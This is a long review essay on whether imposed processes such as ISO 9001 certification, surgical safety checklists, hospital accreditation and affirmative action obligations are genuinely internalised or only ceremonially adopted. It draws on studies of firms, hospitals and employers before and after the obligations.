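Managers who have spent months on certification have reason to say that it worked. Corbett and colleagues avoided this source of bias by using the accounts of publicly traded American manufacturers from 1987 to 1997. Preparing for certification typically takes between six and eighteen months, so they set the baseline two years before certification. They matched each of 554 certified firms with an uncertified firm in the same industry that had similar assets and a similar return on assets (operating income as a share of assets).

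They then subtracted the uncertified firm's change from the certified firm's and called the difference abnormal performance. For example, if a certified firm's return rises from 15% to 16% while its match's falls from 15% to 13%, the certified firm's abnormal performance is three percentage points.

Three years after certification, the average abnormal gain in return on assets was 3.9 percentage points, compared with a starting return of 15.7%. Corbett and colleagues repeated the comparison using five other ways of choosing the uncertified firms. The three-year gain was statistically significant each time, but its average ranged from about 2.3 to 9 points. Only 147 of the 554 firms had data for the full period. In many cases the certified firms' returns had hardly risen while the uncertified firms' had fallen substantially, so certification seems to have helped firms maintain their profitability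 more than increase it.

The certified firms were already more profitable before certification, so Corbett and colleagues matched them with uncertified firms that had similar earlier returns. This could exaggerate the gain from certification, because an uncertified firm picked for one unusually good year would tend to fall back the next year anyway. They found some of this effect when they matched on returns alone, but not enough to account for the gain.

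The researchers could not rule out the effects of other improvements that managers made at the same time, and thought these probably contributed. One of their interpretations is that some firms have a "gene for good management" that certification switches on. A firm without it might gain little from the same procedures.

The accounts also don't show whether people on the shop floor were using the standard. After three years, the ratio of cost of goods to sales had fallen by 3.3 percentage points more at certified firms than at their matches, which suggests that production became more efficient. But the ratio would also fall if customers were willing to pay certified suppliers more. Corbett and colleagues deliberately ignored how deeply each firm had implemented the standard, so their average combines firms that used it with firms that did the minimum to pass the audit. Earlier studies in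 Brazil and Spain found that certification had little or no effect, and in the Basque region more profitable firms were more likely to seek certification but did not become more profitable afterwards.

Beck and Walgenbach found that German engineering firms gained sales by meeting the expectation that they be certified, although the economic consequences differed between East and West Germany. Customers can favour a certified firm without knowing whether anyone there follows the procedures, so higher sales are even weaker evidence of internalisation than lower costs are.

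Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied the effects on employees by comparing certified companies in California with similar companies that had not adopted the standard, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, employment and pay grew faster at the adopters. Injury rates declined slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not change.

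The difference in survival may have caused the figures for employment and pay to understate the benefit of certification. If weak companies without a certificate closed more often, the uncertified companies left to compare were stronger than the original group. The companies might also have differed from the start in ways that the matching did not account for, such as the ambition of their managers.

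The results for safety are modest. A ladder maker that documents its welding to get consistent joints may incidentally make the job less dangerous, but ISO 9001 does not require it to look for hazards to the welder. A firm could follow the standard conscientiously and still injure as many people as before. This would not be means-ends decoupling, because the standard's goal is consistent quality rather than safety.

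### After the certificate lapses

*A survey on ISO 9001 decertified companies* (Delfino, Peixinho and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an average of about 60,000 firms worldwide give up or lose the certificate each year, roughly 18% of those due for renewal, although the underlying data stop in 2015. Researchers can study these firms to see whether a process lasts once the organisation no longer has to show it to an auditor.

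Delfino and colleagues surveyed Portuguese firms that lost their certificates in 2015 and received 27 usable answers. Eleven firms said that while certified they had not kept their procedures up to date with best practice, and nine said that staff had not followed the procedures as written. Four admitted that they had not taken internal audits seriously. All of these firms had previously passed an outside audit. The outside audits still had some effect, since eight firms gave failure to meet the requirements as a reason for losing the certificate. Sixteen said that certification cost too much for its benefits, and ten cited the economic crisis.

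Delfino and colleagues trace the withdrawals to the firms' original motives, which they consider mainly external. Their figures support this only weakly. External reasons accounted for 48 of the 78 reasons firms gave, but the published list contains eight external reasons and only four internal ones. On average, firms chose each internal reason about as often as each external one. Improving internal organisation tied with market share and public image as the most common reason.

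Most of the firms reported no harm to their performance after losing the certificate. Staff may have absorbed the procedures so thoroughly that they no longer needed an auditor, or the procedures may have made so little difference that nobody noticed when they stopped. Earlier studies in Delfino and colleagues' review had mixed findings. One found that former holders performed no differently from other firms and credited the habits they had acquired while certified. Another noted that firms may keep at least part of the system running and save the certification fee. A third found that former holders had weaker finances and that some went bankrupt, but financial trouble may have been why they gave up the certificate.

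Financial results cannot show which explanation is right. A researcher would have to visit the ladder factory a few years later and see whether anyone still looks for the cause when a rung snaps. It would also help to know why the firm withdrew. Only one of the 27 Portuguese firms mentioned the end of a contract that had required the certificate, so the survey provides little evidence about what happens when a customer stops requiring it. In other research that Delfino and colleagues review, the main reason for withdrawing was a lack of interest among customers, which suggests that some firms kept the certificate only while customers wanted it.

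### Total quality management in American hospitals

In the 1980s and 1990s, American hospitals adopted total quality management, a set of principles and tools for preventing defects and continuously improving work. A hospital might form a team of nurses, pharmacists and doctors to find out why patients receive their medicines late, change one step and measure the result. Unlike ISO 9001, total quality management has no single standard that every adopter must meet, so hospitals could choose which parts to use.

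Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization or conformity*, used a survey and archival data to study total quality management in over 2,700 hospitals. They found that early adopters adapted the programme to their own needs and became more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by following what had become the standard form. At first, hospitals could learn from one another how to adapt the programme, but once a standard form existed, the same contacts spread that form.

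This became a well-known two-stage account of how practices spread, in which early adopters want results and later ones want approval. But a late adopter that follows the standard form may still use the programme in its daily work. Its teams may hold every recommended meeting and complete every chart but work on problems that matter more elsewhere, which would be means-ends decoupling.

Kennedy and Fiss, who also studied total quality management in American hospitals, argued that organisations can want both results and approval. In their account, early adopters hoped both to perform better and to look good, and the two motives reinforced each other. Later adopters also cared about both, but more because they feared losing money or standing if they fell behind. They suggested that hospitals are likely to implement the programme more fully when managers see it as an opportunity than when they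 see it as protection against a threat.

On both accounts, late adopters tend to get less out of a programme, but the remedies differ. If Westphal and colleagues are right, a late adopter should adapt the programme to its own problems rather than copy the standard form. If Kennedy and Fiss are right, wanting approval is not a problem, and managers should worry more about introducing the programme mainly as a defence. The surveys of certified firms fit Kennedy and Fiss somewhat better, since firms often had both external and internal motives, and the external ones did not prevent deeper use.

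In both accounts, hospitals' motives only partly explain their results. Later statistical work on American hospitals linked quality improvement programmes to better financial and cost performance only when the programmes emphasised both control and learning. A hospital that only enforces its procedures may give medicines on time without learning why they used to be late.

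## Surgical checklists and accreditation visits in hospitals

A surgical checklist is easier to study than total quality management because it fits on one page, applies to every operation, and is meant to prevent deaths and complications that hospitals already count.

### Three pauses in an operation

The World Health Organization (WHO) designed its Surgical Safety Checklist to get surgical teams to do consistently what most already considered good practice. According to the WHO's *Implementation Manual* (2009), hospitals around the world accept many of the steps as routine but rarely follow all of them. The team goes through the 19 items aloud at three points in the operation. One person, often a nurse, leads the checks and should not let the team move on until it has dealt with each item.

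The first pause comes before the anaesthetic. The nurse and the anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation and its site with the patient, and check that the surgeon has marked the site. This guards against operating on the wrong person or the wrong side. They then go through the risks under anaesthetic, such as an allergy, a blocked airway or heavy bleeding. Surgeons do not always tell the anaesthetist when they expect heavy blood loss, and an anaesthetist who does not know may not have fluids ready.

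The second pause, or time-out, comes just before the first cut. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, because surgical teams change often. Together they confirm the patient, the operation and the site again. The surgeon describes the critical steps, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise any concerns. The team also checks that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour, if the operation calls for them, and that any essential scans are on display.

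Before the patient leaves the room, the team pauses a third time. A nurse confirms that the count of instruments, sponges and needles is complete, so that none are left inside the patient, and reads the specimen labels aloud so that the laboratory does not match a sample to the wrong patient. The team then discusses the patient's recovery and reports any faulty equipment.

A nurse can tick all 19 items in a few seconds without speaking to anyone, and the completed sheet will look the same as one from a team that stopped to discuss them. The manual warns that a coordinator who holds up an operation to do the checks properly may irritate colleagues, and advises hospitals to choose the coordinator carefully.

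### The first trial, in eight hospitals

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. All the patients were 16 or older, and none was having heart surgery.

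The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with any major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Complications fell at all eight hospitals, although the change was statistically significant at only three. The death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the poorer countries and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the richer ones, where the drop could have been due to chance.

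These hospitals had considerable help in introducing the checklist. Each had a local investigator to lead the project, the support of its administration and a full-time data collector. The researchers told each local investigator where the hospital's practice had fallen short, visited every site and helped to train the staff. Each hospital used the checklist in only one to four operating rooms, so the local team had few colleagues to persuade.

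The researchers also tracked six safety measures, including antibiotics on time and a sponge count at the end. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% before the checklist to 56.7% afterwards, so even with this much support, more than two in five patients still missed at least one. None of the eight hospitals had held formal team briefings before, which made these the newest part of the process, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams held them or introduced themselves.

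The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist. Staff who knew that researchers were counting their complications may have taken more care with everything. Haynes and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing operations with and without a data collector watching, and the improvement did not depend on whether one was present. But the teams in both groups knew the study was under way.

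### A mandate in Ontario

The checklist spread quickly after these results. The British National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks, and almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide had used the checklist or expressed interest in it, according to Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required every hospital to report publicly the share of its operations in which staff used a checklist. This put pressure on hospitals to adopt one, and all the hospitals in the study had done so by that September, more than a third of them in April 2010.

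Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals over two three-month periods, one ending three months before each hospital adopted the checklist and the other beginning three months after. They adjusted the results for differences in the patients' age, health and type of surgery. Their results differed greatly from those of the first trial.

| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
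|---|---|---|
| **Deaths, Haynes and colleagues** | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| **Deaths, Urbach and colleagues** | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| **Complications, Haynes and colleagues** | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| **Complications, Urbach and colleagues** | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. No hospital had a significant change in deaths, but after adopting the checklist, six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. Fewer patients returned unexpectedly to the operating room, but slightly more developed deep vein blood clots. Researchers who compare this many outcomes should expect a few to move in either direction by chance.

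### Why the checklist seemed to do so little

The Ontario study was easily large enough to detect an effect like the one in the first trial. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. This excludes anything close to a halving of the odds but is compatible with a modest benefit. If the difference in adjusted death rates were real, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths among the 106,370 patients who had surgery in the three months after adoption.

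Urbach and colleagues found much the same in Ontario when they used longer periods, so their result may not be due to three months being too short for a team to learn to speak up. If teams did need longer, it would be hard to explain why the eight hospitals studied by Haynes and colleagues improved almost at once, with counting begun in the first week of use.

Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. A fifth of their operations were on the eyes, and about 61% were on patients who did not stay in hospital, compared with about 10% in the first trial. Almost everyone survives such operations, so a checklist cannot prevent many deaths. But deaths also did not fall significantly among two groups with far more to gain, patients who did stay in hospital (from 1.71% to 1.58%) and emergency patients (from 4.51% to 4.12%).

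Another possibility is that staff were ticking the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported that they used the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% from then on. A hospital coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, judged whether the team had completed the list. According to *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* in The Hospitalist, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial to accompany the study, doubted the reported figures.

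Records from a Dutch hospital, cited by Urbach and colleagues, give some reason for that doubt. After the checklist became mandatory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose checklist was complete, no lower for those whose checklist was partly completed, and higher for those with none.

The Dutch figures cannot establish that the checklist works when people use it. A team rushing to save someone who is bleeding to death may skip the checklist, and that patient is more likely to die with or without it. Urbach and colleagues thought this kind of selection probably explained much of the pattern. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, shows how often staff can skip the checklist in emergencies: they did not fill it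 in at all in 38% of emergency operations, and they held the time-out in only 67%.

How hospitals introduced the checklist may also have affected the results. The WHO lists early engagement of staff, coaching and continuing feedback among the conditions for success. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals used some special intervention or educational programme, but the ministry did not require formal team training, and hospitals introduced the checklist in different ways. In the other studies that found large benefits, hospitals combined the checklist with extensive team training, or used a longer set of checklists covering the patient's care from admission to discharge.

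The first trial may have overestimated the checklist's benefits. Hospitals whose results improve are more likely to publish them, so the early literature was probably too favourable. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a systematic review of 25 studies, found mixed results. In one of these studies, which covered 45,591 patients at 426 sites in 28 European countries, there was no clear relationship between how countries used the checklist and how many patients died. In a small Finnish study of brain and spine surgery, unplanned readmissions fell from 25.3% to 10.4%, but the fall in total complications could have been due to chance.

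Because nobody observed the operations in Ontario, the study cannot distinguish ceremonial adoption, in which teams ticked the boxes without carrying out the checks, from means-ends decoupling, in which they carried out every check but patients fared no better. Both probably occurred somewhere among the 101 hospitals. The study does show that a hospital can report near-perfect compliance with a safety process without any measurable gain in safety.

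Urbach and colleagues had assumed that hospitals which adopted the checklist before the rush of April 2010 were more enthusiastic about it, but these hospitals had much the same results as later adopters. This differs from what Westphal and colleagues found for total quality management. Adoption date may be a poor measure of enthusiasm here, since all the hospitals adopted the checklist within about two years and in response to the same plan for public reporting.

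### From Michigan to England

Another hospital checklist produced an even more striking early result, and this time researchers studied a government agency's attempt to repeat it. In the Keystone project, more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan adopted a short checklist for inserting and looking after central lines, which are tubes that carry drugs into a large vein. Bacteria can enter the blood along these tubes and cause a dangerous infection. The checklist covered clean hands, antiseptic on the skin, sterile coverings, the best choice of vein and prompt removal of lines that patients no longer needed. Infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 for every 1,000 days that patients had a line in place.

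Between 2009 and 2011, England's National Patient Safety Agency ran a programme called *Matching Michigan* in more than 200 intensive care units. By the end, the infection rate in adult units was 1.48 per 1,000 days, which matched Michigan's. But the units had joined in four successive groups, and those still waiting to join were improving as fast as those already taking part. Infections that patients acquired outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell just as quickly. It was therefore unclear whether the programme had added anything to an improvement already under way.

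To find out why, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Staff at one of the 17 programme units said it had transformed their care. Staff at five said it had boosted work they were already doing, and those at the other 11 attributed little of what they did to it.

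The design of the programmes was partly responsible. The Michigan units held weekly teleconferences at first and met every six months in workshops that participants gradually came to lead. Their staff got to know one another, shared their results and treated infections as a problem they could solve together. English units attended two training events and then never met again. The organisers dropped the English teleconferences because few people joined. With so little contact, most staff assumed that whatever their own unit did was normal.

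The checklist was also new in Michigan but not in England, where the Department of Health had been promoting nearly the same procedures since 2007. Many staff saw little in the programme that they were not already doing, apart from a recommendation to wear hats and masks. At one unit, someone crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

### A programme imposed from above

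Many English staff resented the source of the programme. Since the mid-2000s, central government had set infection targets with severe consequences for hospitals that missed them, policies which staff widely regarded as harsh and coercive. Some saw *Matching Michigan* as the latest of many such demands. One consultant complained that it had been "dumped on top of us from above" and said the same measures would have been more welcome from a professional society. Others suspected the government would use their infection figures to shame them, although the organisers had promised to use the data only for learning.

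The agency had tried to prevent this by appointing respected clinicians to lead the programme, including a former president of the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine, but this did not help much because staff still saw a government body behind them. The former president also co-wrote the study, which gave him some reason to look for explanations outside the programme's leadership. But the study also reports faults in the programme, such as confusing instructions about how to change a unit's culture.

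Pressure from hospital executives could make things worse. A senior nurse described emails demanding to know why the unit had not submitted its data. "So you go back to just tick boxing," she said, and added that her colleagues had lost interest in how they inserted lines. Some units dismissed unwelcome infection figures as bad data. Others took a low rate as proof that nothing needed to change, even where their counts were too unreliable to support that conclusion.

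The unit that changed most had been under the same national policies as the others, and earlier attempts to improve its practice had largely failed. When its staff began to count infections properly, they were shocked by how high the rate was. A young consultant then brought doctors and nurses together. He had a senior nurse watch every insertion and encouraged her to interrupt if anything was wrong, even when a consultant was doing the insertion. Infections fell to zero, and staff described the programme as the first that had come from the unit itself. Formally, it had come from outside, as it had at the other 16 units, so the feeling of ownership came from what people at the unit did with it.

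Outside pressure had not necessarily failed at the 11 units that gave the programme little credit. Staff there said that they had already worked hard to change their practice in response to earlier government policies. Observers mostly saw good practice. Staff at every unit knew the recommended procedures and used them widely, and hand-washing was consistently good. The first English units to join reported 3.7 infections per 1,000 days, less than half of Michigan's starting rate. The study cannot show that the earlier policies caused this, but the findings suggest that staff can take up a practice and come to see it as part of good care while still disliking those who demanded it.

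The observers also saw uneven practice. Staff at only eight of the 17 units understood that they should go through the checklist while inserting the line, rather than fill it in later as a record, and staff at only two always did so. At some units, good practice depended on which senior doctor was on duty. One junior doctor described inserting lines with only a pair of gloves because the consultant worked that way and would not allow anything else. A unit where patients' safety depends on who is on duty has not internalised the procedure, whatever its infection figures.

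Dixon-Woods and colleagues grouped the units by how much credit staff gave the programme, and did not audit compliance. A unit in the lowest group could still have worked very safely, so the findings are better evidence of how staff responded to the programme than of which units protected patients best.

### Deaths during inspection weeks

The observers in England could watch only a few units, and staff may have behaved better while being watched. Researchers can use hospital inspections to measure that effect on a much larger scale. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months. They watch how staff wash their hands, handle medicines and write up patients' notes, among other things. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation.

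Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, compared patients admitted to hospital during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, covering 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. Because the inspectors arrived unannounced, neither patients nor hospitals could easily plan around the visit. The number of patients, their characteristics and the procedures they underwent were similar in the two groups.

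Among patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points. To check whether this could be chance, the researchers repeated the comparison 1,000 times with randomly chosen inspection dates. The real difference was larger than 99.5% of the differences for random dates. Major teaching hospitals had a larger drop, from 6.41% in the surrounding weeks to 5.93% in inspection weeks.

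Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the improvement disappeared soon after the inspectors left. The hospitals as a group fell slightly short of the test that practice should stay the same when nobody inspects. The comparison may understate the difference, because Barnett and colleagues' group without an inspection included many patients who arrived a day or two before the inspectors and were still in hospital during the visit.

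It is less clear what staff did differently. If they had washed their hands more often or followed safety procedures more closely, infections and other preventable harms should have fallen, but the researchers found no significant change in these. They suggest that doctors and nurses were more attentive while someone was watching. Miller quotes Barnett comparing this to drivers who slow down when they see a police car.

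If that is right, the inspections improved something the inspectors were not checking, and a hospital could not preserve that improvement by writing another procedure. The Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to treat every week like inspection week, according to *Patient mortality drops during inspections* in Becker's Hospital Review. But staff who work under that level of scrutiny all year may get used to it and stop responding to it.

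### Compliance before and after a visit

Barnett and colleagues covered seven weeks, which is too short to show whether an inspection has lasting effects. In *The impact of hospital accreditation on clinical documentation compliance* (2014), Devkaran and O'Farrell followed one private hospital in Abu Dhabi for four years. Joint Commission International, which accredits hospitals outside the United States, inspected it in December 2009. Unlike the American visits, this one was announced in advance, and the hospital had a year to prepare.

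Every month, doctors checked about a quarter of the records of discharged patients against 23 measures of quality. Examples include whether a nurse had assessed the patient within 24 hours and whether the surgical team had held the time-out. Devkaran and O'Farrell averaged the measures into a single score and fitted one straight line to the months before the inspection and another to the months after it. Their model can be written as follows, with the last two terms applying only after the inspection:

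score = starting level + 2.19 × (months since the start) − 3.95 − 2.16 × (months since the inspection)

Before the inspection, the score rose by 2.19 percentage points a month as the hospital prepared. Immediately afterwards it dropped by 3.95 points. The monthly trend also fell by 2.16 points, from 2.19 to almost exactly zero. Devkaran and O'Farrell at one point describe this change in trend as a fall in the score of 2.16 points a month, but that would have taken 78 points off the score in three years. Instead, the score levelled off about 20 points above where it had been before the hospital began to prepare.

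Staff therefore let some things slip once the inspectors had gone, but kept most of what they had gained. The inspectors did not return or ask for reports during those three years, a much longer gap in outside checks than the one between the weeks that Barnett and colleagues compared in American hospitals. However, the hospital's own doctors kept auditing records every month, and the same quality manager stayed throughout. A hospital that dismissed its auditors after the visit might have lost much more.

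Some individual measures changed by more than the average. Devkaran and O'Farrell (2015), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, examined 27 measures at the same hospital one at a time. Recorded compliance with the time-out dropped by about 15 points after the inspection. A hospital that failed the safe surgery standard would fail the whole inspection, which probably encouraged staff to take particular care over the time-out as the visit approached. Records of consent for anaesthesia dropped by a similar amount. Accreditation had no significant effect on the hospital's death rate.

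Devkaran, who worked in quality and patient safety for the company that owned the hospital, later helped to study a second one, a 650-bed public hospital in Abu Dhabi that went through three inspections in eight years. In *Impact of repeated hospital accreditation surveys on quality and reliability*, Devkaran, O'Farrell and colleagues report that average compliance was 89.2% before the first inspection, then 95.2% after the first, 96.3% after the second and 97.4% after the third. Compliance also varied less from month to month over time. If staff had been cramming for each visit, compliance should have risen before the second and third inspections and fallen after them, but it hardly changed around either.

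This is the best evidence from accreditation that a process can become routine, but it comes from very few hospitals. *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety*, a systematic review, found only four studies that tracked hospitals over time in this way, three of them by the same research group. The outside pressure also never ended for either hospital, because each would have to pass another inspection within three years to remain accredited.

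Most of the measures in Abu Dhabi also depend on what staff wrote down. A nurse who learns to record every pain assessment will raise the score, whether or not patients receive better pain relief. *The effect of certification and accreditation on quality management* (2014), a study of 73 European hospitals, found that accredited and certified hospitals tended to have stronger clinical leadership and better systems for patient safety and for reviewing their own work, but were no more likely to give patients the care that medical evidence supports.

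## Anti-discrimination law and what remained after the obligation ended

Accredited hospitals always face another inspection, so researchers cannot use them to study what happens to an imposed process once the obligation ends. They can study this under American anti-discrimination law, although it concerns fairness at work rather than safety. The law was vague, and employers responded by creating new offices and procedures. Some employers also took on an extra duty when they won a government contract and were released from it when they lost the contract, so researchers can check, across thousands of workplaces, what lasted after the duty ended.

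In 1961 President Kennedy ordered federal contractors to take "affirmative action" against race discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 then banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin at all but the smallest private employers. Employees can enforce it through complaints and lawsuits. Dobbin and Kalev (2021) note that firms changed little at first.

President Johnson gave contractors a more specific duty with Executive Order 11246 in 1965. Later rules under the order required larger contractors to compare their workforce with the qualified people available locally, then write a plan with goals and timetables for hiring more women and minorities where they had too few. Federal officials reviewed some of these contractors and could bar a firm from government work.

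### How employers' procedures became evidence of compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar, developed the theory of legal endogeneity. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of her book *Working Law* (2016), sets out the theory's steps. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination in general terms, which left employers unsure how to comply. Personnel managers and consultants offered them grievance procedures, diversity training and formal evaluations, and exaggerated the legal risk to persuade executives to pay for these measures.

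As these structures spread, managers and their advisers also changed how employers understood the law. They treated racism as a personality clash, for example, and broadened "diversity" to include styles of dress. Ari Waldman later used Edelman's theory to study privacy law.

When employees sued, company lawyers cited the procedures as evidence that the employer did not discriminate. Judges at first mentioned grievance procedures only occasionally, then began to treat them as relevant. In 1998 the Supreme Court accepted such procedures as part of an employer's defence in certain harassment cases. Employers now had a legal reason to keep the procedures, whether or not they reduced discrimination.

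Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule*, found that judges deferred to these structures more often over time. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, examined how this deference affected case outcomes, using 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge took a procedure as evidence of fair treatment without properly examining whether it worked. In one case, an employee accused her supervisor of harassment. Under her company's policy, she had to report it to that same supervisor and had no protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but still ruled for the company.

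In the district courts, where cases begin, judges deferred to employers' procedures in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, Krieger and colleagues found no deference before 1980, but by the mid-1990s it appeared in almost 30% of opinions. For each procedure a judge deferred to, the employee's odds of winning at least part of the case fell by about two-thirds, almost as much as for a procedure the judge had examined and found adequate.

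Some judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the procedures afterwards. Krieger and colleagues could not rule this out, but they doubted it explained the whole pattern. The association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held when employers asked for a ruling without a trial, a stage at which judges must not draw inferences against the employee.

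The court opinions contain little evidence about which procedures worked inside companies. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), another discussion of Edelman's book, asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective. Answering that question requires data on whom employers hired and promoted.

### Which measures changed who became a manager

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, combined annual workforce reports from 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of when each workplace adopted diversity measures. They compared each workplace with its own past and adjusted for national trends, other personnel policies and the local labour market. The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after a workplace adopted a measure.

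| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diversity committee** | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| **Full-time diversity staff** | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| **Affirmative action plan** | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| **Diversity training** | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| **Evaluating managers on diversity** | +6% | No clear change | −8% |

The three measures at the top of the table make a particular person or group responsible for progress. Someone checks the figures regularly and can ask why a department has promoted no women. After a training session, managers go back to their production targets, perhaps without anyone ever asking whether they changed how they promote people. Training was more effective where an employer had also made someone responsible for progress. Among government contractors, who were usually required to do so, more white women and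 black men became managers after training began.

The gains were often small in absolute terms because so few black employees were managers to begin with. A diversity committee raised black women's share of management from about 1.4% to 1.8% at the average workplace that created one. The reports grouped together all managers above first-line supervisors, so the gains may have come mostly in junior management posts.

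Executives who have just decided to promote more women may appoint a committee as part of that decision, so comparing a workplace with its own past cannot fully separate the committee's effect from the effect of the decision.

### Government reviews and lawsuits

*Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces* (Kalev and Dobbin, 2006) compared the effects of two kinds of outside pressure, compliance reviews and lawsuits, at 814 workplaces over three decades. In a compliance review, federal officials examined how a contractor recruited, hired and promoted people, and could ask it to change its methods. A lawsuit made discrimination more expensive, but managers did not necessarily learn from it what to do differently.

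A workplace's first review, if it took place in the 1970s, raised white women's share of management by about four percentage points at the median workplace. It also raised the shares of black women and black men. These effects lasted into the 1990s, even after Kalev and Dobbin accounted for later reviews. The Reagan administration weakened enforcement in the 1980s. A first review between 1981 and 1992 raised white women's share by only about one point and had no clear effect on black women's or black men's shares. Lawsuits had weaker effects overall, but the change of administration did not alter them.

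Kalev and Dobbin think the early reviews had lasting effects because they changed personnel routines. This is plausible, although the workforce figures do not show which routines survived. Many of the reviewed employers also remained contractors, so the pressure on them had weakened but not ended. About a fifth of the contractors in the sample stopped being contractors at some point, with no statistically significant effect. But becoming a contractor had brought no clear gain either, once Kalev and Dobbin accounted for reviews and affirmative action plans, so there may have been little gain for leaving to reverse.

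### Employers that lost their federal contracts

In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, the economist Conrad Miller (2017) used annual workforce reports from 1978 to 2004 to study employers whose duties as federal contractors had ended. His main sample was 36,030 workplaces whose firms became federal contractors during that period and later lost that status.

Miller tracked the black share of each workplace's employees in the six years before and after the firm's first contract, and did the same around the loss of its last contract. He compared these workplaces with others that had never held a contract, adjusting for workplace size and regional trends. This design works if the timing of contracts depends mainly on what the government wants to buy. In support of this, Miller found that the black share at contractors had not been growing faster than elsewhere before their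 first contract.

In the five years after the first contract, the share rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, from about 13.5%. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract, when the employer no longer had to write a plan or set goals.

In the main sample, growth in the share slowed from about 0.32 points a year just before the obligation ended to about 0.17 points a year afterwards. The slower rate was close to the rate when the employers first became contractors. Growth did not slow in a smaller group of 2,530 workplaces with complete records around the loss of the contract.

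Miller found little sign that employers kept up their efforts in the hope of winning another contract. Four years after losing a contract, a workplace had about an 8% chance of becoming a contractor again the next year, close to the chance for one that had never held a contract. The black share also rose at much the same rate whether or not the employer later won another contract.

Many workplaces shrank after losing their contracts, so the black share of employees might have risen only because other employees left faster. But this share rose about as much at workplaces that grew, where the number of black employees also rose.

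The results differ from those for police departments under court-ordered hiring quotas. Amalia Miller and Carmit Segal, whom Conrad Miller cites, found that the departments kept their gains after the orders ended, but the black share of officers stopped growing.

### Changed values or better hiring methods

Miller argues that the private employers' gains continued partly because affirmative action had led them to invest in better ways of choosing staff. An employer might train personnel specialists, develop a job test or build ties with schools and employment agencies. Most of the cost comes at the start, so the employer may as well keep using these methods after the obligation ends.

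In his model, an employer cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, and has only a rough signal, such as an interview or a recommendation. The employer's best estimate combines the signal with the average for the applicant's group:

estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when the signal is more reliable. An employer that recruits through its white employees' acquaintances may know less about black applicants, so w is lower for them. Even excellent black applicants then look close to average, and few are hired.

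If the weight w is 0.75 for white applicants and 0.5 for black applicants, a new job test that is equally informative about everyone might raise these weights to 0.83 and 0.75. The gap narrows because the employer knew less about black applicants before. An employer that has to hire from both groups at the same rate also gains more from the test, so it has a stronger reason to pay for one.

Some evidence supports this account. Earlier research that Miller cites found that employers subject to the affirmative action rules used more screening methods than similar employers that were not. Larger employers also tend to screen more, and Miller found that the black share of employees rose as a workplace grew. In businesses with a black hiring manager, the share fell as the workplace grew, which the model predicts if those managers were better at judging black applicants. This evidence does not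 prove that screening caused the lasting gains, and Miller could not rule out several other explanations.

One possible explanation for a continued rise in the black share of employees is that managers who worked with more black colleagues gave up their prejudices, which would be a change in values. Another is that new black employees recommended people they knew. The share could then keep rising without any manager deciding to continue a policy, and the employer would not have internalised anything.

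The study is therefore stronger evidence that the results lasted than that the process did. Miller counted employees, so a workplace in his sample may have kept its job test and dropped its affirmative action plan. If managers kept the new methods because they found better staff that way, they had come to value those methods, whatever they thought of affirmative action. Title VII also still applied, so former contractors had lost a specific duty but could still be sued for discrimination.

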